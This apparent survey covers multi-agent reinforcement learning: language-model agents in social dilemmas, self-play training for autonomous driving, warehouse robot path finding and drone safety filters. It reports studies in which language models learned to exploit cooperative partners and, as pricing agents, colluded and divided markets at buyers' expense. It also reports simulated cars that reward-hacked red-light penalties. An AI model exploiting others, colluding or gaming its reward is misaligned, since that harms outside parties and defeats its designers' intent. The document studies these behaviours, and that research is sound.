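The agents in the study's experiments were small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, playing one two-player game. VentureBeat described the study's method as a way to train language-model agents and quoted Meulemans, one of the study's authors, recommending mixed pools to developers. The idea may well carry over to language models, but the study did not test it on them.

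### Language models as learners

Language models are initially more cooperative than untrained networks, but ordinary training can remove this tendency. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on three two-player dilemmas, with each agent maximising its own reward. One was the prisoner's dilemma with neutral action names, so that the models couldn't just recall the right strategy. In another, the players exchanged messages before dividing coins that each player valued differently. The models became greedy in all three games. They could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger, overly cooperative model that the researchers had not trained.

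Piche and colleagues then adapted advantage alignment to language models. The trained agents earned higher joint payoffs and stopped cooperating with greedy partners. In a test like Littman's challenger test, a new agent trained against a frozen copy of a trained agent failed to exploit it. This is stronger evidence than good scores in self-play, though it covers only two players at a time.

Language models can also shape how their opponents learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that opponents that started out more cooperative ended up worse off. The shaping agent had less need to encourage them before exploiting them.

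Some real systems already share resources in this way. Piche and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which web crawlers gathering training data together overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some of them offline, which made the data there unavailable.

In a market, cooperation between agents may harm buyers. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* cites experiments in which language models that set prices for competing sellers settled above the competitive level without being told to collude. In other experiments, the models divided markets among themselves. For the sellers, this is successful cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but it comes at the buyers' expense. A high total reward for the learning agents is therefore little evidence of how people outside the game fare.

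### More than two agents

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested two shaping methods, LOLA and Shaper, in four kinds of dilemma with three to five players. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced Shaper as a simplified form of M-FOS. A single shaper among independent learners often raised the group's total payoff, but the benefit shrank with more players. Shaper exploited the other players in every three-player game.

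Adding more shapers helped in some games and hurt in others. In a game where one player had to clear snow for everyone, more shapers raised the total reward, because they coordinated on which independent learner would do the work. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. It fell when most players were shapers, because they exploited the remaining learners too heavily.

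Games that needed several cooperators were harder, and the number of players was only part of the reason. In one game, cooperation was rewarded only if at least three players cooperated, whether the group had four players or five. If each player chooses at random, at least three cooperate 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% of the time in a group of five, so the larger group was more likely to discover the reward by chance.

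The computation needed for shaping also grows quickly. In a two-action game with n players, a strategy that remembers one round needs 2ⁿ + 1 probabilities, or 5 for two players, 33 for five and 1,025 for ten. A version of M-FOS that observes every policy would need 10,250 inputs with ten players. Souly and colleagues trained 100 candidate groups of shapers at a time, each for 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds, so one generation took at least 10 million rounds. Piche and colleagues note that LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of policy parameters, which rules it out for language models.

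Advantage alignment scales better because it only adds up the other agents' advantages. Duque and colleagues used it in the seven-agent apple game, where agents saw only the pixels around them. In the test, five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two greedy agents. The trained agents scored 1.63, on a scale where a random agent scores 0, and no other method scored above 0.94. Making agents generous wasn't enough, since ordinary learners trained to maximise the group's total reward scored only 0.39.

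This is the best result for shaping in a shared space, but Duque and colleagues selected the best of ten training runs, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works. The formula also has a weakness in larger groups, because it adds all the other agents' advantages into one sum and so can't make an agent punish the one that stripped a bush while helping the five that didn't.

### Preparing agents for a world that reacts

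All of these experiments took place in simulation, with co-players that the researchers chose. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that most AI development doesn't go even this far. Developers train a system on fixed data and test it on fixed benchmarks, but after its release people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response. If J is the system's performance in use and θ its parameters, a change in θ has two effects:

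dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + Σⱼ (∂J/∂πⱼ)(dπⱼ/dθ)

The first term is the direct effect, and the second is the effect of the other agents' responses. When those responses are strong and harmful enough, an update that improves performance in training makes performance worse in use. LOLA's extra term estimates this second effect for one co-player and one learning step.

Perhaps the best reply is that this is a fault of current training methods, not a limit of training itself. Developers could train agents among co-players that adapt, as Weis and colleagues did with standard reinforcement learning. The paper answers that suitable training would not fully solve the problem. A widely released system creates new situations, and others may react to its predictions about them. An agent that models other agents' models of itself also has to stop at some level, and will then treat something as fixed that can change.

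M-FOS weakens the last point, since two M-FOS agents can train together without having to calculate an endless chain of predictions. The first point is harder to answer. Weis and colleagues' agents met co-players drawn from the same pool throughout training, but nobody can draw a representative sample of how drivers or rival companies will respond to a product that doesn't exist yet. Training among varied learners probably prepares an agent better, but its developers would still need to watch how others respond after release and be able to change the agent or the rules around it.

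## Road traffic: what self-play learns and where it fails

Road traffic is a demanding test for these methods because drivers' interests partly conflict, as at the one-lane bridge, and most drivers are strangers. At a merge or crossing, a driver also has only a few seconds to respond to particular vehicles, unlike when choosing a route. Several research groups now train cars for such encounters by self-play in simulation.

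### One network with many driving styles

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator and training system from Apple. Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users with randomly chosen destinations. One neural network controls all of them, from trucks to pedestrians. The system rewards road users for reaching their destinations and penalizes them for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration, among other things.

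The simulator draws new weights for most of these terms for each road user in each episode. The basic collision penalty, for instance, can be anything from 0 to 3. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling, but not the weights or destinations of the others. It therefore learns a range of driving styles. Some cars drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few may drive against the traffic. Although the agents share a policy, they can behave differently because their weights, sizes and destinations nearly always differ.

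Game theorists call this a Bayesian game, in which each agent knows its own payoffs but only the distribution of everyone else's. Suppose each vehicle at the one-lane bridge loses C in a crash, where C is private and drawn uniformly from 0 to 20. If the other vehicle goes with probability q, going earns 3 − (3 + C)q on average and waiting earns q, so a vehicle should go if q is below 3/(4 + C). In the equilibrium where both vehicles follow the same rule, those with C below 6 go and the rest wait. That makes q equal to 30%, the level at which a vehicle with C = 6 is indifferent between going and waiting. Neither vehicle randomises, but neither can predict what the other will do, and both go in 9% of meetings. Gigaflow's cars have more information because they see each other approaching, and a car that isn't slowing down reveals something about its weights.

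Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also added bad drivers. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random.

Training used proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind MAPPO, and skipped about 80% of the recorded steps because the critic had predicted their outcomes closely. A machine with eight GPUs ran 38,400 worlds at once and simulated 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days. At less than $5 per million km, that comes to less than $8,000.

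### Benchmark scores and 17.5 years between incidents

Gigaflow beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks. On CARLA, a simulator that stages hazards such as a pedestrian running into the road, it averaged 94.7 out of 100 over three sets of routes, compared with 88.3 for the best earlier system. On nuPlan, which starts from recordings of real traffic, it scored 93.8 against 92.2. On Waymax, which also uses recordings, it scored 99.2 against 94.3, by a formula that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised themselves. They reviewed Gigaflow's 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged that only five were both avoidable and Gigaflow's fault.

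The CARLA roads were partly familiar, because Gigaflow trained on distorted versions of CARLA's maps. In the other two benchmarks, the recordings mainly supply starting positions and routes. A simple formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets the other vehicles' speeds by keeping a safe gap to whatever is ahead. The traffic is therefore less human than the paper suggests when it describes Gigaflow as driving "amidst human drivers".

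In a separate test, Gigaflow's cars drove only among themselves and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or about 3 million km, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police.

This comparison favours Gigaflow. The test had 50 cars in each world, all with weights that prioritised safety. The researchers removed the random noise from the cars' movements, gave each car an extra 10 cm margin on each side, and used regular traffic lights. No road user was as small as a pedestrian or a bicycle. The result is strong evidence that cautious copies of one driver can share a road for a very long time, but we can infer little from it about how that driver would do among different drivers.

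### A smaller version in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy their cars. Their networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. On the same three sets of CARLA routes, their main network averaged only 23. A simpler network, trained on 11 times as much driving, averaged 25. But it still had only 630 years of experience, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500, and neither of their networks had trained on CARLA's maps, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from network size.

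The main network hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. Much of its shortfall came from wrong turns, standoffs and broken traffic rules.

Some cars learned to run red lights without being penalised. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises a car for crossing that line while it is red. The oncoming lane has no such line, so a car could move into that lane and enter the junction without a penalty.

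Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this trick. They put the rest down to a difference in rules, since CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. An extra penalty for driving through the junction on red would close the loophole. But it isn't clear why Gigaflow rarely ran red lights with what seems to be a similar penalty.

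### Who gives way at a stop line

Sisask and colleagues also set up 63 scenes in which two cars approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. The same network drove both cars, and there were no collisions. However, the main-road car gave way in 59% of the scenes and the side-road car in 41%. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars, the outcome changed in one scene.

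These cars have a workable convention for who goes first, but it differs from the human one. It presumably depends on the cars' positions and speeds or the shape of the junction, since the line makes almost no difference.

Training gave the cars no direct reason to use the line, because crossing it carried no penalty. Sisask and colleagues left the penalty out because most such lines in Tartu mean "give way", and they didn't want cars to stop at an empty junction. Both cars can still see the line and could use it as a signal, like the traffic light at the bridge, so "the side road waits" could be an equilibrium. But if other cars ignore the line, a car gains nothing by using it, so ignoring it can be an equilibrium too.

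If one of these cars met a human driver who follows the priority rule, and each kept to its own convention, they would agree in 41% of the scenes. In the other 59%, both would go at once if the self-play car was on the side road, and both would wait if it was on the main road. The car might adapt to what the human was doing, but these tests did not measure that.

The cars also treated pedestrians inconsistently. They stopped for 39% of the pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the cars gave way in 85% of cases, usually by passing behind them, and cut across in front in the other 15%.

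The training records also suggest that a careful driver can only partly prevent collisions with a careless one. Sisask and colleagues drew each car's collision weight uniformly from 0 to 1, so about 19% of pairs should include a car with a weight below 0.1. Such cars were involved in 49% of collisions, and the other car's weight made little difference.

### Driving among other kinds of traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduced BehaviorBench, which tests the same car among eight kinds of traffic. Its harder half is 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction. A car scores 0 in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The self-play policy in the table was trained with a simple reward, without Gigaflow's random weights.

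| Car under test | Among self-play cars | Among rule-based cars | Among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59 | 45 | 37 |
| Rule-based planner | 29 | 24 | 21 |
| Hybrid of the two | 74 | 57 | 52 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play policy overfits to its training partners. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because self-play traffic seems to be easier for both the self-play policy and the rule-based planner. The rule-based planner had no training partners, yet it also did best among self-play cars. Its score fell by 18% among rule-based cars and 29% among replayed humans, compared with 24% and 38% for the self-play policy.

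The collision rates are more convincing. The self-play policy almost never caused a collision among cars running the same policy. Among rule-based cars, its collision rate was about ten times higher, and training for up to 100 billion steps did not steadily reduce it. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random weights with narrowing this gap, but note that the approach needs a great deal of training.

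The proposed remedy is a hybrid of the rule-based planner and the self-play policy. The rule-based planner compares 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds, and the hybrid normally uses the best. If all 15 would cause a crash, leave the road or make no progress, the hybrid simulates several of the self-play policy's preferred actions for one second each and takes the one with the highest score. It did better than either component in seven of the eight kinds of traffic. In very cautious traffic, the self-play policy alone did slightly better.

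Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, have since reported higher scores in all eight. They started from a self-play policy with random reward weights. They found that most failures of such policies are timeouts, in which a car keeps giving way or gets stuck in a standoff. Their method returns to a moment before the failure and tries again with more cautious or more aggressive weights. If a retry succeeds without causing new or earlier accidents for other vehicles, and a second run confirms this, the policy learns to imitate it under its normal weights. The extra training took 1% as many steps as the original self-play.

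This method counts other vehicles' accidents but not their delays, so a car could still learn to get through by making everyone else wait, much like the bold vehicle at the bridge.

### Half an hour of human driving

If several conventions prevent crashes equally well, a reward for safe driving doesn't favor the one people use. Other-play can't settle this arbitrary choice either. A more direct solution is to give the car examples of human driving.

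Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to imitate a small sample of recorded human driving. They then froze this network, called the anchor, and trained a new policy by self-play. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training minimised

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ E[ D( π_H(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o) ) ]

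The first term is the usual self-play loss. In the second, π_H is the anchor, π_θ is the policy in training, o is what a car observes, and λ sets the strength of the pull towards human behaviour. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D( π_H ‖ π_θ ) = Σₐ π_H(a | o) log[ π_H(a | o) / π_θ(a | o) ]

Suppose the anchor gives way 90% of the time in some situation. A policy that also gives way 90% of the time has a divergence of 0, compared with 0.37 for one that gives way half the time and 1.76 for one that gives way 10% of the time. If two conventions earn the same reward, the difference in divergence can determine which one the policy learns. The divergence is averaged over the situations that the self-play cars get into, so the anchor also influences the policy in situations unlike any in the human recordings, although it may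 be a poor guide there.

After training with 30 minutes of human data and about 60 years of simulated driving, the anchored policy caused collisions in 0.7% of 10,000 new scenes. Self-play without an anchor caused them in 2.1%, and an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving caused them in 1.6%. The anchored policies' collisions were also less severe. In one comparison, the share of collisions with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%.

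The anchored cars collided less but left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, so the share of scenes completed without any accident hardly changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%. With only ten minutes of data, this share fell to 94.1%. The anchored cars also drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds per scene on average instead of 3.8, so some of the reduction in collisions may come from lower speeds rather than from following human conventions more closely. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

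The human drivers in these tests were recordings, so they did not react to the car being tested. A recorded car that went first will go first again, even if the tested car is already in the way. It can also hit the tested car from behind, which is why Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. Such a test can show that a car avoids the paths people took, but not whether people would understand the car or give way to it.

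Another of their experiments, in which they trained cars directly among the recordings without self-play, illustrates the problem. These cars caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of the recorded scenes, fewer than the anchored cars. But they had never met a driver who reacted, and when they drove among copies of themselves, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%.

### A larger model of human driving

In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a much larger anchor, a model trained on a large collection of human driving. During training, this model receives the whole scene as input, while each car's policy receives only the car's surroundings. The model estimates for every car how likely a human would have been to take each action, so it also helps with credit assignment.

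SPACeR swaps the two distributions in Cornelisse and colleagues' divergence, which lets a car commit to one of several human habits without a large penalty. Suppose human drivers behind a parked van overtake half the time and wait half the time. A car that always waits has a divergence of only 0.69 in SPACeR, because waiting is a normal human choice. In Cornelisse and colleagues' formula, the divergence grows without limit as the car's probability of overtaking approaches zero, so the car is pushed to keep every human habit.

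SPACeR scored 0.741 on a standard measure of resemblance to human driving, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.766 for the best imitation model in the comparison. Its policy had about a fiftieth as many parameters as that model and ran about ten times as fast. The quality of the anchor had surprisingly little effect on the score. SPACeR reached 0.73 even with a small anchor that scored only 0.64.

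Chang and colleagues mainly want realistic traffic for testing other self-driving systems. They acknowledge that the measure can penalise reasonable behaviour. For example, a simulated car lost points for driving straight on in a scene where the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

### Training among cars that do not learn

A good driver can also be trained in simulation without self-play. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the car maker Xiaomi, describes a policy that by default is the only learner in its simulation, while the other vehicles follow recordings or simple rules. The policy scored 94.3 on the nuPlan test where Gigaflow scored 93.8.

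The Xiaomi team also let the policy control some of the surrounding cars during training, but found that this helped only slightly on nuPlan. They attribute this to the benchmark, which doesn't reward more natural interaction because its other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model. This explanation is plausible, since Distelzweig and colleagues' rule-based planner scores 92.1 on the same test even though it can't change lanes. Small differences between scores above 90, including Gigaflow's, are therefore weak evidence of how well a car deals with other drivers.

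### Few collisions do not imply an equilibrium

The results above measure collisions, progress and resemblance to human driving, but not exploitability, so they don't show how close the cars are to a Nash equilibrium. In Gigaflow's 17.5-year test, for example, a bolder car might have saved time by relying on the cautious ones to brake. Researchers could check this by running Littman's challenger test on the frozen traffic.

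Self-play with a shared network could plausibly reach a weak form of equilibrium, because each agent's experience changes the network in the direction that raises that agent's own return, with the other agents' behaviour held fixed. If training settles, no small change to the network should improve an average agent's return in the current traffic. A large change still might, as might a policy the network can't represent. The red-light trick also shows that this return may not be what the designers wanted to maximise.

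Low exploitability would not be enough for a car that will meet people. The convention at Tartu's stop lines may well be an equilibrium, in which case a challenger trained among those cars would gain nothing by breaking it, but it could still cause crashes with human drivers. Cross-play with partners that react like people would be a more useful test, but it requires human drivers or good models of them.

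### From simulation to real roads

Most of these policies receive the exact or nearly exact positions of other vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) tried to train a policy that drives from camera images instead. They first trained a teacher policy by self-play with exact positions. They then trained a second network to copy the teacher from simple rendered images in which vehicles are boxes, while the second network controlled all the cars. Finally, they adapted only the image-processing part of this network to real camera data. The resulting policy was competitive on two benchmarks based on real images, but they did not test it on a road.

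Sisask and colleagues consider their collision rates too high for real traffic. They also note that their cars detected everything nearby perfectly during training, whereas real obstacles are sometimes hidden behind walls.

*DriveZero* reports a road test in which Xiaomi installed the policy on a small fleet of vehicles and let it control a car on a crowded city road. The team trained this version with self-play because rule-based and replayed cars don't respond as real drivers do. Separate systems on the vehicle detected other road users, mapped the road and supplied the route. The account of the test refers to a demonstration video but gives no distances or accident rates, so we can't compare the car's safety with that of human drivers or with the simulated results.

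## Robots and aircraft: moving many machines without collisions

A company that runs a warehouse can give all its robots the same software and the same reward, so unlike cars, they don't have to deal with vehicles that someone else controls. The main difficulty is fitting many machines into a confined space. Aircraft and delivery drones are a mixed case because several companies may share the same airspace.

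### Path finding on a grid

Researchers usually study warehouse traffic as multi-agent path finding. The floor is a grid with some blocked cells, and each robot has a start cell and a goal cell. At every time step, a robot waits or moves to a neighbouring free cell. The rules forbid vertex conflicts, where two robots occupy the same cell at the same time, and swap conflicts, where two robots exchange cells in one step and would have to drive through each other.

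The usual measure of a solution is the sum of the robots' arrival times. In the "lifelong" version, a robot gets a new goal whenever it reaches one, and the measure is throughput, the number of goals the robots reach per time step.

Suppose a corridor has five cells in a row, with a bay beside cell 3. Robot A has to get from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 5 to cell 1. Alone, each would need four steps. In the best joint plan, A moves to cell 3 while B waits in cell 4. A then turns into the bay, B passes, and A carries on. B arrives after five steps and A after six.

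A simple rule can fail to find this plan. In PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking), robots choose moves in order of priority. Each robot prefers the cell nearest its goal and can push a lower-priority robot out of its way. If A has priority, it pushes B back to cell 5 and stops in cell 4. B now occupies A's goal and A blocks B's only exit, so neither ever moves again (a deadlock).

*Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) explains how a central search method called LaCAM avoids this. LaCAM uses PIBT to propose the team's next arrangement, but it stores the arrangements it has tried and can force a robot to make a different move, such as A entering the bay. If a solution exists, LaCAM eventually finds one.

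### Choosing separately and choosing together

A learned local policy has a different problem in the corridor. When A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 4, either can enter cell 3 first, but they cannot both enter at once. This is a common-payoff version of the one-lane bridge, with two equally good ways to coordinate.

In *Decentralized Master-Mind*, Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of policy to imitate both solutions to such a corridor, in which either robot goes while the other waits. With three of the policies, the robots could communicate, but each sampled its action separately. These robots chose a workable joint action only about half the time, and otherwise both went or both waited.

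The fourth policy, DMM, lets robots exchange tentative choices before they act. Each robot starts with random preferences and sends them to its neighbours. In each round, its network draws a vote that takes the neighbours' preferences into account, and the robot shifts its own preferences towards that vote. After the last round, it takes its most preferred action. This exchange links the robots' random draws, much as a shared coin would. The share of workable joint actions was 94.8% with four rounds and 99.9% with twelve.

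This result depended on Vyaltsev and colleagues replacing 80% of the votes with the correct action throughout training. When they reduced this share to zero, DMM did no better than the other policies.

### Search, rules and learned policies compared

In October 2025, Jain and colleagues wrote that learned methods still lagged well behind search. Their method, LaGAT, combines the two by using a neural network to guide the moves tried by LaCAM, a search algorithm. On crowded maps, it found better solutions than search alone.

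A year later, the gap had closed on a standard set of 1,600 tasks with 32 to 8,000 robots. Vyaltsev and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Type | Tasks solved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMM, larger network | Learned | 1,598 | 8.3 |
| DMM, smaller network | Learned | 1,593 | 2.3 |
| HMAGAT | Learned | 1,576 | 48.1 |
| LG-LaCAM | Central search | 1,569 | 5.6 |
| LaGAT | Search guided by a network | 1,543 | 2.9 |
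| MAPF-LNS2 | Central search | 1,411 | 8.4 |

The larger DMM's solutions were on average 1.8% worse than the best solution any of the six methods found. LG-LaCAM's solutions were usually as close to the best, but some very poor ones on mazes and narrow maps raised its average gap to 21.3%.

All three learned policies had central help, so these figures don't show that robots acting alone can beat a central planner. A central "shield", a version of PIBT, replaced conflicting moves, and a second central rule stopped the team from returning to earlier arrangements. The limits also differed, with 600 seconds per task for the methods with search and 5,000 simulated steps for the learned ones. In separate tests without a shield, the larger DMM solved every warehouse task with 192 robots and 92% of city-map tasks with 256.

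*Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) compared methods for lifelong path finding using 10,000 simulated robots. The table gives goals reached per step, with computing time per step in brackets.

| Method | Type | Warehouse | Map of Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choe's policy | Reinforcement learning, central | 42.31 (8 ms) | 32.99 (9 ms) |
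| SILLM, fixed guidance | Imitation, with PIBT | 42.25 (13 ms) | 21.62 (13 ms) |
| SILLM, traffic-aware routes | Imitation, with PIBT | 35.40 (277 ms) | 30.02 (300 ms) |
| WPPL | Central search | 42.79 (1,809 ms) | 19.86 (1,187 ms) |
| PIBT | Priority rule | 19.07 (7 ms) | 14.92 (7 ms) |
| Follower | Reinforcement learning, local | 8.52 (2,629 ms) | 8.78 (3,903 ms) |

In the warehouse, Choe's policy nearly matched the best search method in about a two-hundredth of the time. One network processes the whole map once per step and scores the possible moves in every cell. Each robot combines these scores with the way to its own goal, and a final calculation reduces conflicts over the same cell. Choe trained the policy on small maps with at most 140 robots, without a planner to imitate, and the only reward was the number of goals the whole group reached.

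The robots also seem to have learned a convention for using narrow passages. When the policy looked four steps ahead instead of one, the share of robots that entered a narrow passage and turned back fell from 12.3% to 7.1%. In the passage that Choe illustrates, traffic became almost entirely one-way.

The policy's throughput drops abruptly when the map is extremely crowded. Its reward does not account for fairness, so a few robots could wait a long time without much effect on the total. The policy also needs a central computer, unlike Follower, whose robots act on local observations. Follower's poor result suggests that reinforcement learning alone does not explain Choe's success.

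### The million-robot result

In August 2026, Sputnik Arabic reported that a neural network from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and the research institute AIRI had coordinated a million virtual robots on one map with 99.9% success (*ذكاء اصطناعي روسي ينسق حركة مليون روبوت على خريطة واحدة*, 2026). CNews had earlier identified the system as MAPF-GPT-DDG and said that the research appeared at a 2025 robotics conference (*В МФТИ научили нейросеть управлять движением миллиона роботов*, 2026). The paper is *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2025).

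The network learned entirely by imitation, without rewards or trial and error. Its first version learned from about a billion examples to copy the moves of LaCAM\*, a variant of LaCAM that keeps improving its solutions. Andreychuk and colleagues then looked for points where the network's own moves had made the remaining task take much longer. They had LaCAM\* solve the task again from those points and trained the network on the corrected moves.

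The map was a square of 2,048 by 2,048 cells. The 1,048,576 robots filled a quarter of it, but there were no walls or corridors, and every goal was within 64 cells of the robot's start. The network got 99.9% of the robots to their goals. Roughly a thousand didn't arrive, so it did not solve the task as a whole, though it did solve the same kind of task with 524,288 robots. The million-robot run took 512 steps and about 24 hours, or almost three minutes per step. Andreychuk and colleagues compared the network with other learned methods on small maps, but ran no other method in the million-robot test.

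This is good evidence that a small network can reproduce a planner's decisions for a very large group in open space, but it provides no evidence on whether reinforcement learning can find such decisions or whether independent learners would reach an equilibrium.

Vyaltsev and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier paper, later ran a harder test with 1,048,576 robots in mazes where walls filled 29% of the map and goals could be anywhere. The smaller DMM brought every robot to its goal in all four mazes, taking an average of 4.3 hours on four processors. PIBT by itself got 89% of the robots to their goals before the time limit, although each of its steps took less than a third as long as DMM's.

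DMM used reinforcement learning only after a million rounds of imitation training. For each practice task, the method ran 24 attempts and made the choices from the better attempts more likely. It scored attempts by how long robots spent away from their goals and how often other robots or walls blocked their moves. This second stage generally raised success rates on the smaller benchmarks, especially with many robots. The million-robot test included no imitation-only version, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed at that scale.

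### Games between machines in continuous motion

Real machines don't jump between cells, and they may have different owners. A dynamic game describes their motion with a joint state x, which contains everyone's positions and speeds, and a control uᵢ for each machine, such as its acceleration. Machine i minimises its own cost

Jᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(x, u₁, …, uₙ)

subject to the laws of motion and to

‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ ≥ d for every other machine j

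where pᵢ is its position and d the minimum distance. The cost might combine travel time, energy and discomfort. The distance constraint is shared, so whether one machine's path is allowed depends on where the others go.

Such games are hard to solve in general, but there are efficient methods for linear–quadratic games, in which motion is linear and costs are quadratic. Li and colleagues describe an approach that solves a series of these simpler games:

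1. Guess everyone's controls and simulate the resulting paths.
2. Near those paths, replace the equations of motion with linear ones and each cost with a quadratic one.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of this simpler game.
4. Move the controls towards that equilibrium, and repeat until the paths stop changing.

If the procedure converges, it usually reaches a local equilibrium, in which no machine gains by changing its policy slightly. The simpler game cannot include hard constraints, so the basic version replaces the minimum distance with a penalty that rises steeply when machines come close.

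Repeating these calculations while the machines move can be too slow. Li and colleagues' guided policy search uses them during training instead. From a sampled state, it simulates the current neural-network policies for 10 or 20 steps and solves just one linear–quadratic game around the resulting path. The first control in that solution, ǔᵢ, serves as advice, and training adds a penalty for ignoring it:

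cᵢ(x, u₁, …, uₙ) + ρ ‖uᵢ − ǔᵢ‖²

All the machines get advice from the same equilibrium, which helps them settle on the same one when there are several. In a two-agent linear–quadratic game, ordinary policy gradients cycled. A weight ρ of only 0.001 was enough to bring the agents close to the equilibrium, even when the advice was deliberately inaccurate. A larger ρ pulled them towards the bad advice, so it makes sense to reduce ρ during training.

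The trained networks chose their controls in about 1.6 milliseconds, while the repeated calculation took 49 milliseconds for three cars forming a line in one lane and 640 milliseconds for six simulated basketball players. A machine using a trained network doesn't need a solver, but it still needs the joint state of all the machines as input. Li and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and judged the larger games by total reward rather than exploitability.

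### Why an equilibrium can be unsafe

Suppose two robots meet head-on and should pass 2 metres apart. Each one's cost is the square of its own sideways swerve, plus k times the square of the shortfall from 2 metres. If each moves to its own right, the equilibrium gap is

4k / (1 + 2k)

which is 1.33 metres for k = 1 and 1.90 metres for k = 10. Both robots are playing best responses, but the gap is too small at every value of k. There is also a mirror-image equilibrium in which both move left. If each robot follows a different one, they swerve to the same side of the path and may collide.

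A control barrier function deals with the distance separately from the cost. It is a function h of the state that is positive when the machines are safe and zero at the limit. For two drones, h can be the distance between them minus the minimum distance. A safety filter then enforces

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. In words, the drones may approach each other, but only at a speed proportional to the distance they have to spare. If they have 0.5 metres to spare and α is 2 per second, they may close at up to 1 metre per second. As h shrinks, the permitted closing speed shrinks with it, so h never becomes negative.

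The filter replaces the proposed controls with the nearest ones that satisfy the inequality. If the policies would fly two drones towards each other at 0.8 metres per second each, the filter cuts both speeds to 0.5.

This can cause a deadlock. If the drones are heading straight at each other, the smallest correction is always to slow down and never to turn, so they end up hovering at the minimum distance, safe but unable to reach their goals. A common remedy is to add a sideways component to the motion, which works if both drones turn to their own right, but not if one turns right and the other left.

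The guarantee also depends on how hard the drones can brake and how current their information is. A drone may be moving towards an obstacle too fast for any available braking to satisfy the inequality. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (2026) studies drones that share a radio channel, so each drone's information about its neighbours gets older as the swarm grows. Predicting the neighbours' current positions let the swarm tolerate 1.4 to 2.3 times as long between messages, but a fixed, wider safety margin made a bottleneck less safe.

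### Drones that fly without the filter

A central safety filter needs a constraint for every pair of machines, so 20 drones require 190 constraints. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured 16.9 milliseconds per filter calculation for 20 agents, a third of the time available between control decisions. They therefore used the filter during training and tried to do without it afterwards.

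A standard reinforcement-learning method trained with the filter collided in 98% of test episodes without it. During training, the filter had corrected every dangerous action the policy proposed, so the policy never experienced the consequences and could learn to overvalue those actions.

Gadipudi and colleagues made two changes. Their policy learned only from the safe actions that the agents had carried out. It also learned to copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision states, which the agents would rarely reach while the filter was on. For machines that can change velocity instantly, they prove that small errors don't build up. For example, if the policy never exceeds the permitted closing speed by more than 0.1 metres per second and α is 2, the distance never falls more than 5 centimetres below the minimum.

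When agents sensed only their surroundings, the policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three agents. In the most crowded of these scenes, 5% to 7% of agents did not reach their goals. Policies given information about the whole scene had collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes under the same crowded conditions. A policy trained with three agents avoided collisions in groups of up to eight, but not in larger groups.

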